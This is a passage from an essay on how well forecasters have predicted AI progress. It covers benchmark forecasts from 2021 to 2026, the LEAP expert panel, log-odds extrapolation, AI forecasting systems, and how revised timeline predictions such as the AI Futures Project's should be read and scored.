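The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google published on the day of the first deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the ten-month forecast would have looked quite good, but the 22-month forecast would have been just as bad.

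First-year results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. The MMLU score was 67.5%, above the forecast of 57.1%, and a video-recognition score was slightly above its forecast. The score on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

Hypermind's forecasters may have missed partly because they earned only about $20 per question on average and the website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought a wider distribution might have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026, with no limit on the width of its distribution. AI reached 50.3% in 2022, which was already around the 75th percentile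 of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022, one year ahead. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, which is about as much evidence of good calibration as two results can give. Metaculus did slightly better. Forecasters had apparently learned a lot from one bad miss, at least for forecasts one year ahead.

### Forecasts made in 2025

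Many of the newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to record monthly forecasts of AI for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding paper, says that policymakers constantly consult experts, but hardly anyone has systematically mapped what experts believe. Experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same LEAP questions. In the second round, in August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts were computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff.

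LEAP can also repeat a question to see who has changed their forecast. It first did this in its eighth round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most LEAP questions have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, so they provide little evidence yet about accuracy two to three years ahead, except where AI has already passed a forecast.

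That has happened quite often. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. The horizons below are measured from the date of each forecast to its deadline.

| Question | Forecast | Horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | At most 16 months | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
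| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | About a year | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 | At most 16 months | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | At most 16 months | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | Todd: 7% | About 28 months | Solved in September 2026 |

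Only the last row has a horizon of two to three years. The other rows show forecasts that were wrong over shorter periods, which gives little reason to think the forecasters would have done better over longer ones. Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks. He had also forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, a level AI had nearly reached four years early.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert, answering the programming question in late 2025, expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But a reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to those AI had already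 solved. Because each problem is worth almost seven points, a couple of lucky solutions can make a forecast look terrible. Todd's later figure of 53% makes luck a less likely explanation.

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. AI solved a first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and hundreds of other open problems by October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

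Revenue is the only subject on which Todd may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though his range included much lower figures. Of the five LEAP forecasts he reviewed, three results were within his ranges or on course to be, and the other two were far above them. He also reviewed his March 2025 essay, which described what a continuing trend would mean by the end of 2026, 21 months later. He judged about three of its numbers on track and three or four too slow. He had expected most of the economy to carry on as normal, and it has.

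Most forecasts expected progress later than it came, and company leaders were the main exception. Todd found that their dates were somewhat early, and that readers would have done well to take a promise of six months as six to 18. Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced" within three to six months. That roughly fits Todd's rule if it means code at leading AI companies, but misses badly if it means all code.

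How to apply the rule to longer promises is unclear. "Two years" means two to six years if delays grow in proportion to the promised time, but two to three if delays stay at a few months. LEAP's questions should eventually help, because company leaders and the panel disagree most about the years before 2030. The leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger, while the average expert gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would closely match a scenario of that kind.

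### One year ahead, with overestimates

The AI Digest survey is a useful comparison because its 421 participants were unusually open to the idea of fast progress: half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They made their forecasts around the start of 2025, for the end of that year. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts and the actual results.

| Measure | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
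|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

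The starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so some respondents answered without knowing about it.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. That is a much better record than the tournament's, although forecasting one year ahead is easier, and these forecasters had already seen AI progress exceed expectations.

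The forecasters also overestimated some outcomes. They predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high, partly because developers were working so hard to improve their results on it. Cotra came third in the survey despite overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The median forecaster expected public concern about AI to grow several-fold, but it barely rose.

Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Epoch AI suspects this was partly because forecasters started from an out-of-date figure. The true annual rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

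Forecasts about danger had mixed accuracy. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for AI acting autonomously, and both went up. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also went up, though the median forecaster had given that only a 30% chance. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats. The organisers voided the fourth question, which was about persuasion.

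People who expected human-level machines before 2030 scored about the same on their forecasts as people who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results did little to settle which group was right about when such machines will arrive. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise rapidly and still think they are weak evidence of when AI will do everyone's job.

### Ranges that can't all be right

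Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, found a way to detect overconfidence without waiting for the outcome. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI, each for both 2027 and 2030. For questions about quantities, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. The topics included the value of AI companies, how many theorems AI would be the first to prove, and how much damage an AI disaster might do.

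Carlini (2025) published the answers a few months later. One question asked what share of human contestants AI would beat in a programming contest by 2027. Carlini could already tell that at most half the respondents would be right, because their ranges were narrow and centred on different values. If three people answer 20–40%, 50–70% and 80–95%, for example, at least two of them must be wrong, because no result can fall inside more than one of those ranges. Carlini saw the same narrowness throughout the survey. If the respondents were well calibrated, their ranges should contain the answer about 90% of the time, averaged over many questions.

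Respondents could make their ranges as wide as they liked, even 0% to 100% for the programming contest. One person put the value of the top AI companies between $2 billion and $20 trillion, while others were 90% sure it would be between $300 billion and $500 billion. Overconfident answers came both from people who were sure that AI would soon take every job and from people who were sure it would come to nothing.

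Some respondents were probably wrong about the state of AI on the day they answered, an error that better extrapolation would not have fixed. Their ranges for the programming contest ended below the halfway mark, which Carlini thinks AI had already passed. Many also gave prices for using AI well above $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although one good model already cost about that much.

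Carlini hadn't graded any questions when he published, and the 2027 deadline hasn't passed yet. But on the question about theorems, forecasters whose ranges stopped at a handful have almost certainly missed, because AI had been the first to prove hundreds by October 2026 and that count can't fall. Carlini himself had given at least a 10% chance that language models wouldn't advance much more in two years.

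His respondents were volunteers from one website, so we can't infer much about AI experts from the exact share who were overconfident. But they resemble the people in the psychology experiments whose 95% ranges contained the true answer 43% of the time, and it would be surprising if experts weren't overconfident too.

### Why the forecasts were low

Todd blames two errors for most of his misses. The first was giving too much weight to an older, slower trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a number halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

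In January 2026, the best model had a METR time horizon of about five hours, and the older trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra added a few hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months implied about 50 hours, and the midpoint between the two trends, measured in doublings, was about 32. The actual figure was about 40 hours in November.

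Leaning towards a long-run trend is generally reasonable, since many bursts of speed fade. It becomes an error when the forecaster has a reason to think the faster pace will last and gives that reason too little weight. The error is also larger at two to three years, as the gap between the projections of 600 and 5,000 hours for the end of 2028 shows.

Todd's second error was to read percentages as if equal gains were equal amounts of progress. A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow near 0%, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. Log-odds straighten that curve:

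log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Take an invented benchmark on which AI's odds of solving a problem become four times as good every year, starting from 1 to 49.

| Year | Odds | Score | Forecast made after year 1 by adding the same number of points each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% | |
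| 1 | 4 to 49 | 8% | |
| 2 | 16 to 49 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 64 to 49 | 57% | 19% |
| 4 | 256 to 49 | 84% | 24% |

Progress is perfectly steady in this example. The forecaster who measures progress in points sees a gain of about 5.5 points in the first year, expects the same gain again, and two years later is wrong by a factor of three. MATH forecasters were in about the same position in 2021, when the score was 7%.

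The same arithmetic makes optimistic forecasts harder to meet when scores are already high. Going from 71.7% to 88% on SWE-bench Verified, as the AI Digest forecasters expected, would have meant almost tripling the odds of solving a task. The curve is steepest at 50%, so the score was already well past that point when some of the forecasters argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part.

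Extrapolating in log-odds still requires judgement about where to start. Around the end of 2024, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and a year later the best score was 40.7%. Extending that year's progress to the end of 2026 gives a forecast of 96% if the starting point is the 2%, or 60% if it is the 24% from a few weeks later. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. I wouldn't conclude that starting from the 2% is the better method, because it happened to include one very large jump and another happened to follow.

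People also took a benchmark's difficulty as a sign that progress on it would be slow. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, someone told them it was pointless because AI was so far from being able to do it. The group itself wrote in the MATH paper that, if existing trends continued, progress would need better algorithms, not just bigger models. Better methods arrived quickly. AI Digest forecasters who expected slow progress on Cybench also tended to mention how hard it was, without using that to estimate a rate of improvement.

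How hard a benchmark is for people is a poor guide to how long it will stay hard for AI. Scores on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, rose from 7.3% in its first paper to 49% within a year. Looking up a dozen such histories takes an afternoon, and doing so would have given the MATH forecasters a reason to widen their ranges, even if they couldn't see where the improvement would come from.

Todd's 7% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem reflected a subtler version of the same belief. He thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. That was reasonable in 2025, and many mathematicians agreed. His forecast would have looked good if the gap had been real.

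### A general bias, or a few surprises counted many times

Forecasters underestimated AI in 2021, in 2022 and again in 2025. They may systematically underestimate the pace of progress, in which case readers should assume faster progress than a forecast predicts. Alternatively, many of the misses may have come from the same few surprises, which affected everything at once.

The tournament shows how much the assessment depends on whether outcomes are linked. If its four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and forecasters that wrong should change their whole method. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the same as for the least likely one. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 8.6%, so if the outcomes were that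 closely linked, the experts' miss could have been bad luck.

The outcomes were linked. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all test how well AI reasons about written questions, and better language models raised scores on all of them. Likewise, the 2025 and 2026 outcomes for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR time horizons and the Millennium Prize problem all depended on whether the faster trend continued. As with the 20 correlated claims earlier, dozens of misses may provide only as much information as a few independent ones.

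If forecasters are equally likely to underestimate or overestimate progress each year, and the three years are independent, the chance that they underestimate it in all three is 1 in 8. That is only weak evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, and it is weaker still because the three years aren't fully independent.

Other forecasts seem to have been about right or to have overestimated progress. Alexander reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and concluded that, overall, the experts had got the pace "just right". Before 2022, Metaculus users had, if anything, expected slightly too much progress, though the evidence for this is weak. AI has moved more slowly than *AI 2027* described, and most of the striking predictions for 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated progress. Even Cotra's correction may have gone too far. In March 2026 Cotra guessed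 that the METR time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but in November it was below 50 hours.

The evidence for a real bias comes more from the causes of the misses than from their number. Extrapolating percentage scores in a straight line makes forecasts too low when scores are low and rising, which is when people tend to ask about a new benchmark. Treating difficulty as a barrier also makes forecasts too low. Neither error depends on luck, so forecasts probably do tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks that AI still mostly fails. Todd says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, which is encouraging, though less than a year had passed.

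Outside benchmarks, a general rule to predict faster change would do harm, because it would have improved the forecasts of revenue but worsened those of public concern. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people earned their reputations in AI forecasting by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that this method either can't be used for politics or gives the wrong answer. Nardo's example is "What 2026 Looks Like", where the technical claims held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. As politics has more influence on what happens with AI, a good record on benchmarks will be weaker evidence of a forecaster's reliability.

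### AI systems that forecast AI

AI systems are now about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, the first time any AI had done so. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

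On questions from summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, and it was down from 20 points a year earlier. The top four individual participants were still human.

A simple trend predicted well when AI would match superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through AI's Brier scores. The best AI it had tested scored 0.101, superforecasters scored 0.081, and AI was improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute therefore projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI reached parity a few months earlier than projected, well inside the range.

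Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months. A single 5% event is weak evidence of a pattern, but this was a short-range forecast, made when AI was already close to the top of FrontierMath. Alexander adds that some experts deny there is an anomaly.

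One possible explanation is that caution works well on ordinary questions. Forecasters do well on them by checking how often similar things have happened and assuming that little will change, and AI is very good at looking up these base rates. Predicting "no change" did well in the 2022 tournament for the same reason. A system that has learned this habit from thousands of ordinary questions may also apply it to questions about AI, the field where it has worked worst in the past few years.

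Nobody knows yet how well AI forecasting systems predict events two to three years ahead, because the ones that match superforecasters are too new for any of their forecasts at that range to have resolved.

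## Changing a published prediction

Someone who publishes a forecast for the end of 2028 will see two years of new models and measurements before it resolves. Keeping the original number would waste that information, but critics often treat any change as an admission of error. A change can instead be a sign of good forecasting, or result simply from the passing of time.

### Which numbers should drift

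A forecaster shouldn't expect their probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027, to drift in a particular direction. If they say 30% today but expect to say 50% next year, they should give a higher number now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* calls this principle conservation of expected evidence.

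The essayist Joe Carlsmith discusses people who became much more worried about AI risk when GPT-4 came out. Their reaction makes sense if GPT-4 was better than they had expected, but if they had seen such a model coming, they should have been worried already.

In April 2025, the invented forecaster with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 0.8 gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose the forecaster looks again in April 2027. There is a 19% chance that AGI has arrived, which would raise the probability to 100%. Otherwise it falls to (0.32 − 0.19)/0.81, or about 16%. The average is still

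0.19 × 100% + 0.81 × 16% ≈ 32%

So the probability will most likely fall, even though its average doesn't change. A long run of small decreases is normal for an event that could happen any day but hasn't. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* defends people whose opinions creep in one direction like this against the complaint that they should notice the trend and jump to its end. The invented forecaster has no reason to go straight to 0% after moving from 32% to 16%.

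The median date does drift. If the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived after two years, the 19% of the probability that lay in those years is gone. The new median splits the remaining 81% in half, so it is the date by which the original distribution gave about a 60% chance. That point is 0.245 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve:

new median = 4 × e^(0.8 × 0.245) ≈ 4.9 years after the start

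The median has moved from April 2029 to February 2030, although nothing surprising has happened in AI. The mean doesn't drift this way if we count both the case where AGI has arrived and the case where it hasn't. The mean arrival time is 1.4 years in the first case and 6.5 years in the second, and their weighted average is the original 5.5 years.

Waiting doesn't necessarily make the forecaster more certain of the date either. The 80% range was 9.7 years wide at the start and 9.8 after two years without AGI. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of data should narrow its forecasts. The project replied that on average it should, but that uncertainty could grow if AGI came to seem further away, because the probability would spread over more years.

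A probability can also swing too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a rational forecaster's beliefs move, on average, by as much as their uncertainty shrinks. For a yes-or-no event, the squares of all the changes in the probability, including the last one to 0% or 100%, have an expected total of p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. This is about 0.22 for a first forecast of 32%. Each swing between 30% and 60% adds 0.09, so three of them exceed the expected total.

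A single forecast whose squared changes add up to more than the expected total could be bad luck, but a forecaster who exceeds that total on average over many claims is overreacting to news. The test doesn't detect a forecaster who ignores news. Someone who correctly says 32% at the start and never revises it makes one large move when the question resolves, and the expected square of that move is 0.22, the same total expected from someone who updates correctly along the way.

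### "Three years away" for a decade

People often mock forecasters for whom a technology is always a few years off. But the invented forecaster would sound much like that after a long wait, even with no other news:

| Years without AGI | Median, in years after April 2025 | Median remaining wait, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
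| 10 | 13.6 | 3.6 |

This forecaster could honestly keep saying "about three years" from 2027 until well into the 2030s. A long wait is evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimated time remaining stays about the same as the years pass.

The invented forecaster differs from someone making a bad rolling claim in the confidence expressed. At the outset, the forecaster gave a 31% chance of waiting more than six years, and each later "three years" meant only even odds. Four such windows in a row would all fail 1 time in 16, compared with 1 time in 10,000 if the forecaster had meant 90% each time. A reader should therefore count the windows that have closed, check that the claims were about the same event, and compare the failures with the confidence expressed.

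Elon Musk has repeatedly made new predictions about self-driving cars after earlier ones failed. In December 2015 he expected Tesla to have complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he said that more than a million robotaxis would "for sure" be on the road the next year. In January 2021 he was highly confident that the cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. None of this happened on time, and when Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it still had employees on board to supervise. The three predictions covered separate periods. If they were independent, three failures would be unremarkable at even odds, with a chance of 1 in 8, but at 90% confidence the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Missing the earlier predictions does not seem to have lowered his confidence much.

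The case against Amodei is weaker because the two predictions are about very different events. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI resembling a generally well-educated person, over an hour or so of conversation, could be two or three years away. In March 2025, in the submission that Redwood Research examined, his company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, again about two years away. Chatbots plausibly passed the conversational test before the three years ended in August 2026, but powerful AI has to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

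It is fairer to compare Anthropic's date with Amodei's January 2026 estimate of "one to two years", which he qualified by saying it could take considerably longer. In ten months, the early end of the window moved by a few months at most and the late end by about nine. The prediction has slipped somewhat, but the first window for powerful AI has not ended. If it ends without powerful AI and Anthropic confidently announces another two-year window, the comparison with Musk will be much fairer.

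According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, though the team inferred the first two from other probabilities he had given. His median reached 2027 in December 2022 and was still 2027 in January 2025, so the remaining wait shrank by about two years. For a lognormal forecast with a sigma of 0.8, two years passing without AGI would by itself have moved the median about nine months later. Keeping it at 2027 therefore implied that AI was about nine months ahead of his expectations.

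### One team's dates for automated coding

In 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their dates several times and published their reasons. In April 2025 their main milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match the output of an AI company's programmers if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. Two versions of their model gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for errors in the model that he couldn't identify.

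In December 2025 the team replaced both the model and the milestone. The new milestone, an "automated coder", is somewhat easier to reach than the old one. It is met when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The team has since twice moved its medians for this milestone earlier.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
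| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two using Lifland's median inputs and the old milestone. The old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew ever faster, or September 2028 if they grew at a steady exponential rate. The new one gave December 2031. The team divided the five-year gap as follows:

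- **About two years:** AI gives less help with research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored the way software research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from halfway-capable AI.
- **About one year:** the team changed its estimates of various inputs.
- **About one year:** the team expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.
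- **About one year:** the new model counted the computing power that experiments need, as well as the people.

Only about 0.6 years of the gap came from METR time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the revision came from correcting the model, so it is weak evidence about whether AI had slowed down. Kokotajlo noted that the result conflicted with his own sense that automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

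That deference is risky because such models can be very sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the new model's 33 inputs could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

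The April revision was based more on events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added results for three new AI models and METR's revised measurements. Both showed time horizons growing quickly, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. They also mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

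Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% time horizon he thought it would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. If growth is steady, about a third of his revision came from this lower requirement rather than from expecting faster progress.

The team described its August forecasts as only slightly shorter, but its method changed more. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added forecasts based on revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. His median was earlier because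 he relied on the full model, which also counts AI's effect on its own development.

The forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue agreed closely, and the team found this encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

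### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the team made a much bigger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

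The team now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

When a forecaster sees something they thought had a 4% chance, either their model predicted progress that was too slow or the measurement is off. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that the measurement has been misinterpreted, despite having at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would do better to lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI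 asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, in which case part of the acceleration wouldn't be due to AI.

Tadepalli also argues that the report is evidence about automating AI research, not about how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything. Someone who expects a long delay between the two, perhaps because AI would need data from other fields, learns nothing about that delay from the report. This seems right, and it applies to revisions generally. News about one step should change the predicted date of a later step only to the extent that the first step was delaying it.

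Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the updates were in the right direction but overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster internal progress. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. If the METR report was predictable, the August forecasts were wrong to give it so little chance. In that case, the team was right to make a large correction in November, though how large it should have been depends on whether Tadepalli's doubts about the speed-up are justified.

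### What the reports of a "delay" compared

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". As described earlier, the articles mixed up different statistics and forecasters. The quantities involved had changed by different amounts:

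| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the scenario's title | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Model's date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 | About 5 years |

(The changes in the medians treat "2028" and "2031" as the middle of those years.)

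Part of the apparent delay already existed when the scenario came out. The Independent even quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The team contacted the publications, but only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

Most of the 2.5-year delay in Kokotajlo's median was a change of mind, since the passing of nine months would have moved a lognormal median like his by only about six weeks. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, but they used the wrong starting point. By April, however, the team had moved its AGI medians about 1.5 years earlier.

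### Scoring a forecast that changes

If a forecaster changes a probability several times, a grader has to decide which version to score. Suppose a claim stays open for 30 months and then comes true. Gia says 40% for the first six months and 90% after that. Hugo says 60% throughout. Ida joins three months before the end and says 90%. Meanwhile, the median of a larger group is 40% for six months, 70% for the next 21 and 95% for the last three. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

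| | First forecast | Average over time | Average difference from the group on the same days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gia | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.055 |
| Hugo | 0.16 | 0.16 | +0.025 |
| Ida | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.008 |

Scoring the first version rewards foresight, so Hugo beats Gia. It is the only one of the three methods that tests whether anyone can predict AI two to three years ahead. But it gives no credit for learning, and it scores Ida too highly because she waited until the answer was nearly obvious. A grader should use it only to compare forecasts made at about the same time.

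Averaging over time rewards people who respond quickly to news, so Gia now beats Hugo. Ida still comes first, because she skipped the difficult months. Comparing each forecast with others made on the same day removes that advantage. Gia does best because she reached 90% long before the group did, while Ida does slightly worse than the group she joined. This method rewards knowing something before other people do, but anyone can get a score near zero, and so look average, by copying the group.

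Time averages have another trap when an event can happen early and close the question. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, and expects it in month 10 if it happens at all. If it doesn't, the question stays open for 30 months. When the grader divides the total penalty by the number of months the question was open, each early forecast counts three times as much if the event happens as it does if it doesn't. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting

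(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

instead of the honest 30%. The grader can fix this by always dividing by the planned 30 months and adding no penalty for the months after the event.

### Keeping the record usable

This scoring is possible only if the old versions survive. Cotra's revision in March 2026 was a new post that repeated the January median and percentiles before explaining why they now looked too low. The AI Futures Project keeps each author's forecasts on separate pages with the date in the address. When Todd scored his essay from March 2025, he linked to an archived copy so that readers could check what he quoted. But that copy dates from February 2026, so readers can't use it to tell whether the text changed in the first eleven months. Archiving a forecast on the day it appears is safer. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) preserves evidence in a similar way, with an archived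 copy attached to each news item that bears on a prediction.

A short correction can stay on the original page if it has a date. The introduction to *AI 2027* labels its note about modes and medians as a November 2025 addition, and the team's grading of the scenario shows the original figure of 65% above the later figure of 75%. A useful change log would also record whether each change came from new evidence, a corrected mistake, a new definition or the passing of time. Readers could easily misread the five-year gap between the team's two models without that breakdown.

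Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would shorten his forecast if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue doubled or less. He would also shorten it if benchmark trends, especially time horizons, continued at the same pace, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Such a list makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence later. He could have improved it by saying how far each result would move his median and what he would do if revenue tripled.

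It also matters when the forecaster writes the checkpoint down. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a METR time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen from a historical 210 days to about 135, so progress was faster than usual, but there was no big jump. The comparison is informative, but it would be more convincing with a dated record of the eight-hour figure from before the result.

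A regular schedule also helps, because a forecaster who chooses when to update can wait for news that makes the forecast look good. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. It published its second-quarter update late, in August, and its next one early, in November, because it considered the news urgent. An extra update does no harm if the regular ones still appear when the news is dull or embarrassing.

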